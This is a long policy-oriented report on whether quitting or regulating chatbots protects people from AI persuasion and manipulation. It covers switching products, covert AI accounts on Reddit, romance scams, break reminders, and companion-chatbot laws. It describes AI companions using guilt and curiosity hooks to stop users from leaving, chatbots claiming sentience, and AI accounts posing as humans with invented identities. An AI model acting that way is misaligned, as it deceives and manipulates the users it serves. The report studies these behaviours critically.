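The effect of persuasion can fade after people have already acted on it. In another part of their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about the charity gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave everyone who returned another £1. The earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on donations, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

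The sum here was tiny and the cause was good. A fraudster who used the same skill to take someone's savings would need the persuasion to last only until the victim sent the money. It is also becoming easier for users to move money on a chatbot's advice, or without much thought. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly let AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, transfer assets.

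Voting is similar, because only the voter's opinion on the day counts. In a study by Lin and colleagues before Canada's 2025 election, people who had talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The study recorded intentions rather than votes, but if such a shift lasted even a week, a conversation in the final days of a campaign could affect the result. Voters who regretted their choice a month later would have to wait for the next election.

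People do not act on everything a chatbot convinces them of. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 points, and that rise could be due to chance. Participants may have been less sure than their ratings suggested, or worried about looking foolish. That worry would not hold them back from private acts, such as buying something or cutting off a sister.

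Broken relationships are among the harms that users and their families report most often, and repairing one requires the other person's consent. Some of the Claude users described earlier regretted sending a message Claude had written for them as soon as they saw the reply. Leaving at that point would have prevented further messages, but it would not have undone the one they had already sent.

Users may never learn what happened to the secrets they shared with an AI system. Uninstalling an app does not by itself delete what a person typed into it. The young woman who left her Replika companion could still log in several years later, and it told her it had missed her. Deleting the account may remove the company's copy, but it can't make anyone forget what they have read or reverse a decision they based on it.

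In most of the political experiments, more than half of the effect was gone within about a month. Delaying a large payment or a family quarrel for a few weeks might therefore protect people better than leaving the chatbot after they have acted. None of these researchers tested a waiting period, and it would help less if the person kept talking to the chatbot.

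## Does quitting one product end the exposure?

Quitting a product protects users only if the influence does not return another way. People who quit one chatbot can start using another within minutes, and some AI reaches people who never chose it or do not know it is there.

### Moving to a rival

Users who changed chatbots used to start again with one that knew nothing about them. Claude can now take less than a minute to import what ChatGPT or Gemini has stored about a user, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. Google announced similar tools for Gemini in *Make the switch* (2026). Google's tools carry over chat history as well as users' preferences, relationships and personal context.

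Cheap switching makes exit possible for people who would lose too much by giving up AI altogether. In the earlier example, a user who valued a chatbot at $25 a week and suffered $10 worth of harm from it had good reason to stay. But suppose a rival is just as useful and does only $2 worth of harm. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the weekly harms from the old and new chatbots and *s* is the one-off cost of moving, switching pays for itself within *n* weeks if

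$$n\,(h_1 - h_2) > s$$

This user gains $8 a week, so even $20 worth of trouble pays off in three weeks.

A user who switches apps still needs to know which alternative is better. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of six apps, the share of replies to a goodbye that were manipulative ranged from zero on Flourish to 59% on PolyBuzz. A PolyBuzz user who moved to one of the other five apps at random would face a rate of about 26% on average, while a Chai user would go from 13.5% to about 35%. Switching at random therefore tends to help people who leave the worst apps and harm those who leave better ones, at least on this measure.

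When attached users switch products, they often want the same companion back. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes at least six people who moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, the French assistant Le Chat or a model they ran themselves. They generally copied its stored memories and their own instructions to the new system. One said the companion on Grok "still says all the same things that he did on ChatGPT". Many said their companion had encouraged the move.

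These people left because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate towards users with companions, not because they felt manipulated. Whether such a move reduces manipulation depends on where the manipulation came from. If the old company's instructions or training caused it, the user may leave it behind. If it was part of the character, such as a boyfriend's jealousy, the copied instructions will probably reproduce it on Grok.

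Imported memories might also make a second opinion less independent. Gemini had no earlier memories of Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical discovery when he asked about it. A chatbot that starts with a note describing the user's idea as a great discovery might be less likely to question it. This is speculation, but someone who leaves a chatbot because it misled them would be wise to start the next one with an empty memory.

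Users may continue a relationship with an AI companion even after the product closes. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who moved their companions to another platform, as Doubao's users could do by switching to Maoxiang, or rebuilt them by connecting to a model directly. Those who moved then depended on the new platform's models, memory and policies. Moving didn't always work, and one user said the companion "felt like someone different rather than the one I knew". According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), users of the companion app SpicyChat could still reach the same companions through its website after the app disappeared from Apple's App Store and later stopped working on iPhones.

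We have little data on how many people switch to another AI product after a closure, a price rise or a ban such as Character.AI's on minors. According to the newsletter writer aiblewmymind in *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data*, Anthropic reported during the ChatGPT boycott of early 2026 that its daily sign-ups had quadrupled. But some of the new users may have kept using ChatGPT, and others may never have used it.

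Stored memories can also keep people from leaving a product. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, argues that attachment turns into dependence on a platform because the company controls the companion's memory and behaviour. One user had copied old conversations into another account "so I could continue with the same characters". Import tools make leaving easier, but they can't reproduce a particular model's conversational style.

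Switching products may not delete the old data either. A user quoted in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) complained that there seemed to be "no way to fully delete all chats with a bot". If someone imports those chats into a new service, two companies may hold the same private chats.

### Assistants that come with something else

In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp without any request from users, placing it prominently on the screen and building it into the search bar. In July the Italian Competition Authority (2025) began investigating whether Meta was abusing its dominance in messaging. The authority warned that users could become "locked in" or functionally dependent, because the assistant's answers seem to improve as it learns about them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Antitrust Bites*, Meta could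 turn more than 120 million European WhatsApp users into Meta AI users.

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Meta then banned rival general-purpose assistants and later let them back for a fee, which regulators thought amounted to another ban. On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access during its investigation (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta called this "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029.

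The order makes it easier to switch assistants but doesn't help someone who wants WhatsApp without AI. It aims to protect competition, and competing assistants could all be manipulative. The Commission's July 2026 measures on Google's Android, which the law firm Hausfeld summarises in *Reaching tipping point*, likewise concern how AI assistants work with the phone's operating system.

A dispute over Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, bears more directly on whether people can refuse AI. Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to Australian home plans in October 2024 and raised the annual price of a personal plan from A$109 to A$159. The Australian regulator ACCC, in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, alleges that the company told about 2.7 million customers to accept both changes or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was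 still available at the old price, but the ACCC alleges that subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation into similar conduct in July 2026.

None of these cases involves manipulation by the assistants themselves. An assistant opened by a button in WhatsApp can't persuade anyone who never presses it, and ignoring the button is much easier than giving up an AI companion. The button matters more to someone who is trying to stop using AI, because they see it whenever they message a friend.

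People are less free to quit an AI system when an employer or school requires it, or when a company's customer service has no human option. Many such systems handle narrow tasks, which limits what they can persuade people of. But a company could gain from a customer-service chatbot that talks people out of refunds, and a customer who closes the chat may lose the refund anyway.

### AI accounts that pose as people

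People can't decide to leave an AI if they think they are talking to a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply, assigned to posts at random. The generic replies used only the post. The personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had inferred from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on past replies that had won deltas.

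| Type of reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% |
| Human | 3% |

The human figure averages all replies, including careless ones, so it is easy to beat. Still, the personalised replies had a higher success rate than about 98% of the forum's expert persuaders. Personalisation added little, since the gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error.

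The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that had since disappeared. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing argument, the reported success rates are too high. A delta also records only that someone changed their mind at the time, on a forum where people have asked for counterarguments.

The researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the replies. Some may have had private doubts, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

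The experiment drew furious criticism, and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The people who received the replies had not consented, and the forum's rules banned AI comments. Accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

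The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued the topic was important enough to justify it. They said disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

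Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments after the moderators released them. The AI claimed an identity or personal background in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Another AI model classified the comments, and people checked samples of its work. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules requiring AI to identify itself are not enough. Someone willing to present an AI as a rape victim would presumably ignore such rules.

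Covert AI can also build a personal bond. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% installed a harmless app at its suggestion, compared with 18% at the human's. The sample was small and the partners recommended different apps, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The participants had also agreed to form relationships with strangers online, which may have made them less suspicious than usual.

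It is hard to tell how common covert AI persuaders are. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*, but many are probably simple spammers. Reuters reported that the link-sharing site Digg cut staff in March 2026 after failing to win enough users and struggling with what it called an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts.

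Other evidence is more reassuring. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments and found that AI-written ones had not increased faster in communities where people seek information than in comparison communities. This doesn't rule out a similar rise in both groups, or AI comments that detection software misses.

People who left whenever they suspected an AI would often be wrong. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit community that judges whether images and videos are AI-made. Its collective verdicts were right 72% of the time, and it increasingly mistook real media for AI. Suppose someone could judge both AI and human accounts with 72% accuracy, and 50 out of 1,000 accounts were AI. They would flag 36 of the AI accounts but also 266 of the 950 humans, so about seven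 in eight of the conversations they left would be with humans.

Platforms can check accounts in ways that users can't. Reddit now asks suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them, but only in "rare" cases, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

### Influence through people who use AI

Someone who never uses a chatbot can still receive messages that one wrote. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* includes interviews with 34 romance scam insiders, all of whom reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Deleting a ChatGPT account would not protect their victims, who are talking to a real person who uses it.

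Other people's chatbot use can also affect someone in more ordinary cases that don't involve fraud. When a flattering chatbot makes a user less willing to apologise, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the conflict is harmed too, without having seen the conversation. People who received the romantic messages that Claude wrote for users may not have known that an AI was involved.

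AI may also change the tone and content of public debate. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links AI help in writing political comments to greater ideological division but less hostility. The researchers inferred AI help from a detection score, so some comments they classed as AI-assisted may have been written without AI.

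Quitting a chatbot doesn't directly protect a user from its influence through other people. That influence is probably weaker on average, because the person passing it on can reject or correct what the chatbot wrote. But a false claim may also be more convincing from a sister than from a chatbot.

### Which systems can people leave?

Quitting can work against AI that people chose, recognise as AI and can do without or replace. That covers companion apps and most personal use of general-purpose assistants, although habit and attachment make some hard to leave. People can usually ignore a built-in assistant even if they can't remove it, but refusing a compulsory one may mean losing a job or a place on a course. To escape covert AI accounts on a forum, people would have to leave the forum and lose contact with its real members, and the next forum might have covert accounts too. When AI influence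 reaches someone through a friend or colleague, that person may have no AI product to quit.

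## Which rules and design features make leaving easier, and do they work?

Governments have begun to regulate companion apps and general-purpose assistants, the systems people can most easily leave. Some rules protect users' ability to leave, others restrict how a chatbot may behave, and a few bar certain users from the product. Nearly all are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from similar measures in social media, gaming and gambling.

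### Rules about goodbyes

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service bots that don't. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cited here in a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, requires providers to offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or typed keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not continue the conversation to keep the user there.

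The rules protect people who want to end a conversation more than those who want to quit the service. They let users delete their chat records but set no procedure for closing an account or cancelling a subscription.

Two American states, Oregon and Washington, have passed rules on how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye, cut down or quit, but the rules protect only minors and take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026) compares them in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Oregon requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment when a minor wants to leave, or from making any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington's law is similar but also covers statements designed to discourage breaks, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026).

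The differences in wording affect which tactics the rules cover. The curiosity hook, which held people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, arouses neither guilt nor sympathy, so Oregon's farewell rule probably wouldn't cover it. Washington's rule on breaks might, and China's rule almost certainly would, because the hook continues a conversation that the user has asked to end.

China's rule is also easier to check. An inspector can see whether a chatbot kept talking after a goodbye, but may struggle to decide whether it gave "excessive" praise, which Washington also restricts. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to vague terms in the bill and called for clear, testable requirements based on concrete product features.

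Since July, nobody seems to have published an audit of how Chinese companion apps respond when users say goodbye. An audit would be simple to run, since De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 goodbyes per app. Researchers could do the same in Washington before and after January, using accounts registered to minors. But even perfect compliance would save most users little time, because farewell tactics delay the average departing user by only seconds. The main benefit would go to attached users who might otherwise decide not to quit when the companion pleads with them.

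### Rules against manipulation itself

Rules that restrict manipulation throughout a conversation could do more than rules that make leaving easier, because they would also protect people who never notice the manipulation. China's measures forbid providers from pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships. They also forbid psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

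Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to hand over their savings might meet that test, but one that delayed a user's goodbye by a minute would not. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but loneliness does not obviously fit any of these categories.

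The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to bind companies soon.

A draft of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), does not include this requirement. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won changes to the bill, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games,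 according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

| Measure | Leaving or taking a break | The chatbot's behaviour | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (July 2026) | Must stop when asked; reminder every two hours | No inducing dependence or manipulating decisions | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| New York (November 2025) | No rule on leaving; "not human" notice every three hours | Suicide and self-harm protocol | No restriction |
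| California (January 2026) | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Suicide and self-harm protocol; limits on sexual content for minors | No restriction |
| Oregon (January 2027) | No guilt-laden replies to minors who want to leave; break reminder every three hours for minors | No variable rewards or simulated romance for minors | No restriction |
| Washington (January 2027) | No guilt-laden replies to minors who want to leave; no discouraging breaks | No excessive praise or simulated romance for minors | No restriction |
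| EU AI Act (February 2025) | No specific rule | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No specific rule |

JCOTS counted 16 states that passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts 12, probably because it covers only companion chatbots. Most state proposals include crisis protocols, extra protection for minors and notices that the chatbot is not human.

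Someone harmed by a breach of California's law can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. China's fines stop at about $30,000, even when someone has died or been seriously harmed, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A fine that size is trivial for a large technology company, but regulators can also order a service to close.

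### Reminders to take a break

New York's law requires a notice to every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that (New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025)). In California, known minors also get a suggestion to take a break, but adults do not. China requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use, and a pop-up for users who show signs of dependence.

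Few conversations are long enough to trigger these reminders. Public Citizen put use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes a day, so a typical user would rarely reach two hours in one sitting, let alone three. Someone who talks to a companion for five hours a day in short bursts might never see a reminder. Gluck notes that California's law does not define how long a pause restarts the clock. Two bills that Virginia considered in 2026 would have required notices every 30 minutes, which many more people would see.

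No trial seems to have tested break reminders in chatbots, but gambling offers a close comparison. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a real gambling website that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. With a plain message, 0.67% of those players ended their session. With a fuller message, which told them among other things that few people play for so long, 1.39% did. People who have just played 1,000 games are unusually absorbed, as is anyone who has talked to a companion chatbot for three hours.

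A TikTok prompt that appeared after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. Teenagers could continue past the prompt by entering a passcode.

Reminders might work better if they made stopping easier. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App one sec*, followed 280 people who used an app that interrupts them whenever they open a distracting one, makes them wait briefly, and then offers to close it. People accepted the offer 36% of the time. In a separate experiment, the offer to close the app helped most and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. The 280 users already wanted to cut down, and they faced the choice before they started scrolling, whereas a chatbot reminder appears in the middle of a conversation.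 Still, a chatbot reminder with a short pause and a button to end the conversation would probably do more than the text that most laws require.

The wording of reminders could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* that telling isolated people their one source of support isn't a person may distress them. Many users, however, already know this and would learn nothing from New York's notice.

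Notices that a chatbot is an AI might matter more to people in delusional spirals, whose chatbots often claim to be sentient. A pop-up every three hours is weak protection against a chatbot that contradicts it in between, so Washington also requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human. JCOTS recommends a permanent on-screen label, which wouldn't interrupt anyone, and a separate break reminder every two hours. That seems a sensible compromise, since a break reminder need not mention that the companion is an AI. How much distress either version causes is unknown.

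### Limits and self-exclusion

The evidence is stronger for limits that people set in advance than for reminders. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, daily limits reduced use even though people had chosen them freely, probably because most people could not override them immediately.

Such limits would be harder to apply to chatbots. Someone who blocks a companion app can open its website or turn to another chatbot. Blocking ChatGPT would also prevent people from using it for work, and phone settings can't distinguish a spreadsheet question from a conversation with a virtual boyfriend. OpenAI could, for example by letting users cap the time they spend in role-play. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension shows that a limit across products is feasible on a computer, but it could not stop people from using their phones.

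Mandatory limits have a weaker record. China restricted minors' time on online games in 2019. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen (*No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*). Their data did not separate children from adults, so the analysis could have missed a fall among children. Minors may also have used adults' accounts, as teenagers could with a chatbot.

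Self-exclusion goes further than a daily limit. A gambler asks a casino or website to bar them for a set period, and usually can't cancel early. This helps people carry out a decision to leave and stay away, but only if they have already made that decision. Sally Gainsbury's 2014 review of casino schemes found that participants generally gambled less and felt better, although few problem gamblers signed up and many broke the agreement. Those who signed up had often reached a crisis, and some would have improved anyway.

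A national register closes some of the gaps. Sweden's covers every licensed gambling company, so people who exclude themselves can't switch to another licensed company. But in Håkansson and Widinghoff's (2020) survey of 997 online gamblers, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, 38% of those who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway, most often at online casinos. That figure is rough because only about 70 respondents had ever used the register.

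A self-exclusion register for chatbots would be easier to get around than one for gambling. Gambling companies have to check who their customers are and handle their money, whereas many chatbots are free and need only an e-mail address. Excluding someone from all general-purpose assistants could also make them lose their job. A narrower scheme, in which a companion app keeps an account closed for six months at the user's request, would need no national register. It would help the user in Shen's study who kept reinstalling an app, if they did not open a new account or download a rival app.

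### Easier deletion

One-step deletion helps people who have decided to leave but never get round to it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) studied bank card records for ten popular services and found that such people are common. When a bank replaced a customer's card, the subscription lapsed unless the customer entered the new details, and cancellations jumped. Many of the customers whose subscriptions ended this way had apparently been paying for a service they no longer wanted.

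JCOTS recommends a "friction-free exit" for users of all ages, which would ban manipulative designs that make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. This would go beyond the American laws in the table, which protect leaving only for minors. The ban would probably help inattentive subscribers most, but many of them have stopped opening the app and so may be at little risk of manipulation. Easier deletion would not help people who keep reinstalling an app.

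### Taking the product away

Character.AI removed minors' access rather than making it easier for them to leave. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered that limit, Fortune (2025) reported. It also gave them lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

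KQED reports that even with the taper, Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, feared that losing their companions could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed but note that several users described it as "absolute hell". Neither her fears nor the users' complaints show how many teenagers the ban harmed or protected.

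Nobody appears to have published figures on what the banned users did next. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks, and some teenagers may have passed as adults. Others probably moved to a chatbot they already used. In a Pew survey that JCOTS cites, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

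Moving to another chatbot might have made some teenagers safer. JCOTS describes a test in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis on 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants referred them to specific sources of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion apps. A teenager who moved to ChatGPT may therefore have got a better response in a crisis, while one who moved to a smaller companion app may have been no better off.

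The company also offered a replacement called "Stories", in which teenagers choose characters and steer a structured plot, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. That could suit people who used the app mainly for fiction, since the escapist role-players in Shen's study usually found other creative outlets helpful. It offers less to teenagers who wanted someone to confide in. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) welcomes the attempt to keep teenagers safe but says the ban also stopped playful, creative experiments. Comparing users who were just under 18 on 25 November with those who had just turned 18 would show more about the ban's effects than any of these accounts, but it would require the company to share its data.

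New York has enacted a ban on minors using AI companions on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar minors from AI companions altogether.

China's measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but adults lost theirs too when Doubao and Qwen closed their companion features on the day the rules took effect. The companies may have decided that a side feature was not worth the legal risk. Most of Doubao's 382 million monthly users in June presumably used it for other things, and it is unclear exactly when an affectionate chatbot starts to "induce" dependence. A broad rule about chatbot behaviour can therefore lead companies to remove a feature for everyone.

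Adults who valued their companions, particularly those who felt no compulsion to use them, have a fair complaint about this. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that she prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans. When closures happen, she thinks companies should help users mourn, save their memories and move their characters. China's rules require advance notice of a closure where possible but do not specify how much. Three months, the notice Doubao gave, would be a reasonable minimum.

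### Endings that give closure

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed how a relationship ends. They made four prototypes to show what such a design might look like. One companion is a cloud with a built-in lifespan, so the user knows from the start that it won't last. Another directs the user towards goals in their own life. A third keeps role-play within limits and labels it as fiction. The fourth ends by helping the user carry social skills into human relationships.

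The designs draw partly on the psychology of bereavement. In one well-known account, people adapt by alternating between facing the loss and getting on with life. On that account, a companion that merely stops responding helps with neither. The designs also fit the researchers' finding that users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. But the researchers built the prototypes to prompt discussion and did not test whether they reduce grief or help anyone stay away.

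An emotional ending could also backfire. A farewell conversation made one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees doubt her decision to delete Replika, and a company could easily turn a farewell into another attempt to keep the customer. It would be safer to cancel the account first and then offer a goodbye to those who want one, with no button to undo the decision. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye, so their results can't show whether it helped, but a study that assigned the farewell at random would.

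### Who should be responsible?

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, argues that American laws let users decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and makes providers responsible for protecting them. Xin compared a draft of China's measures with the New York and California laws. The newer laws in Oregon and Washington have moved some way towards the Chinese approach for minors.

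The case for leaving the choice with users is strongest for adults. People want different things from a chatbot, and no regulator can tell from a transcript whether a romance with a chatbot is comforting a widow or isolating her. JCOTS notes that American free-speech law may also protect a user's right to receive a chatbot's output, though it was too early to know whether anyone would challenge the state laws on that ground. JCOTS also acknowledges that the evidence that particular design features cause harm is limited, and it recommends reviewing any new law's effects after a year.

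But choice protects only people who notice a problem, and most of the people manipulated in Sabour and colleagues' study did not report one. The company writes the instructions, trains the model and sees the usage data, so it can remove a manipulative reply for everyone at once. It also profits from long conversations, which is a reason not to rely on its goodwill. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective.

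Default settings could combine the two. JCOTS suggests that chatbots start with limited flattery and no romance, and that users opt in to intimate features and follow-up questions. These defaults would protect people who never open the settings, and adults could still change them. They would do little for someone who is already attached and turns everything on, and a company could nag users until they opted in. But adults who want a companion that pleads with them to stay would at least have to choose that at a calmer moment than when they are saying goodbye.
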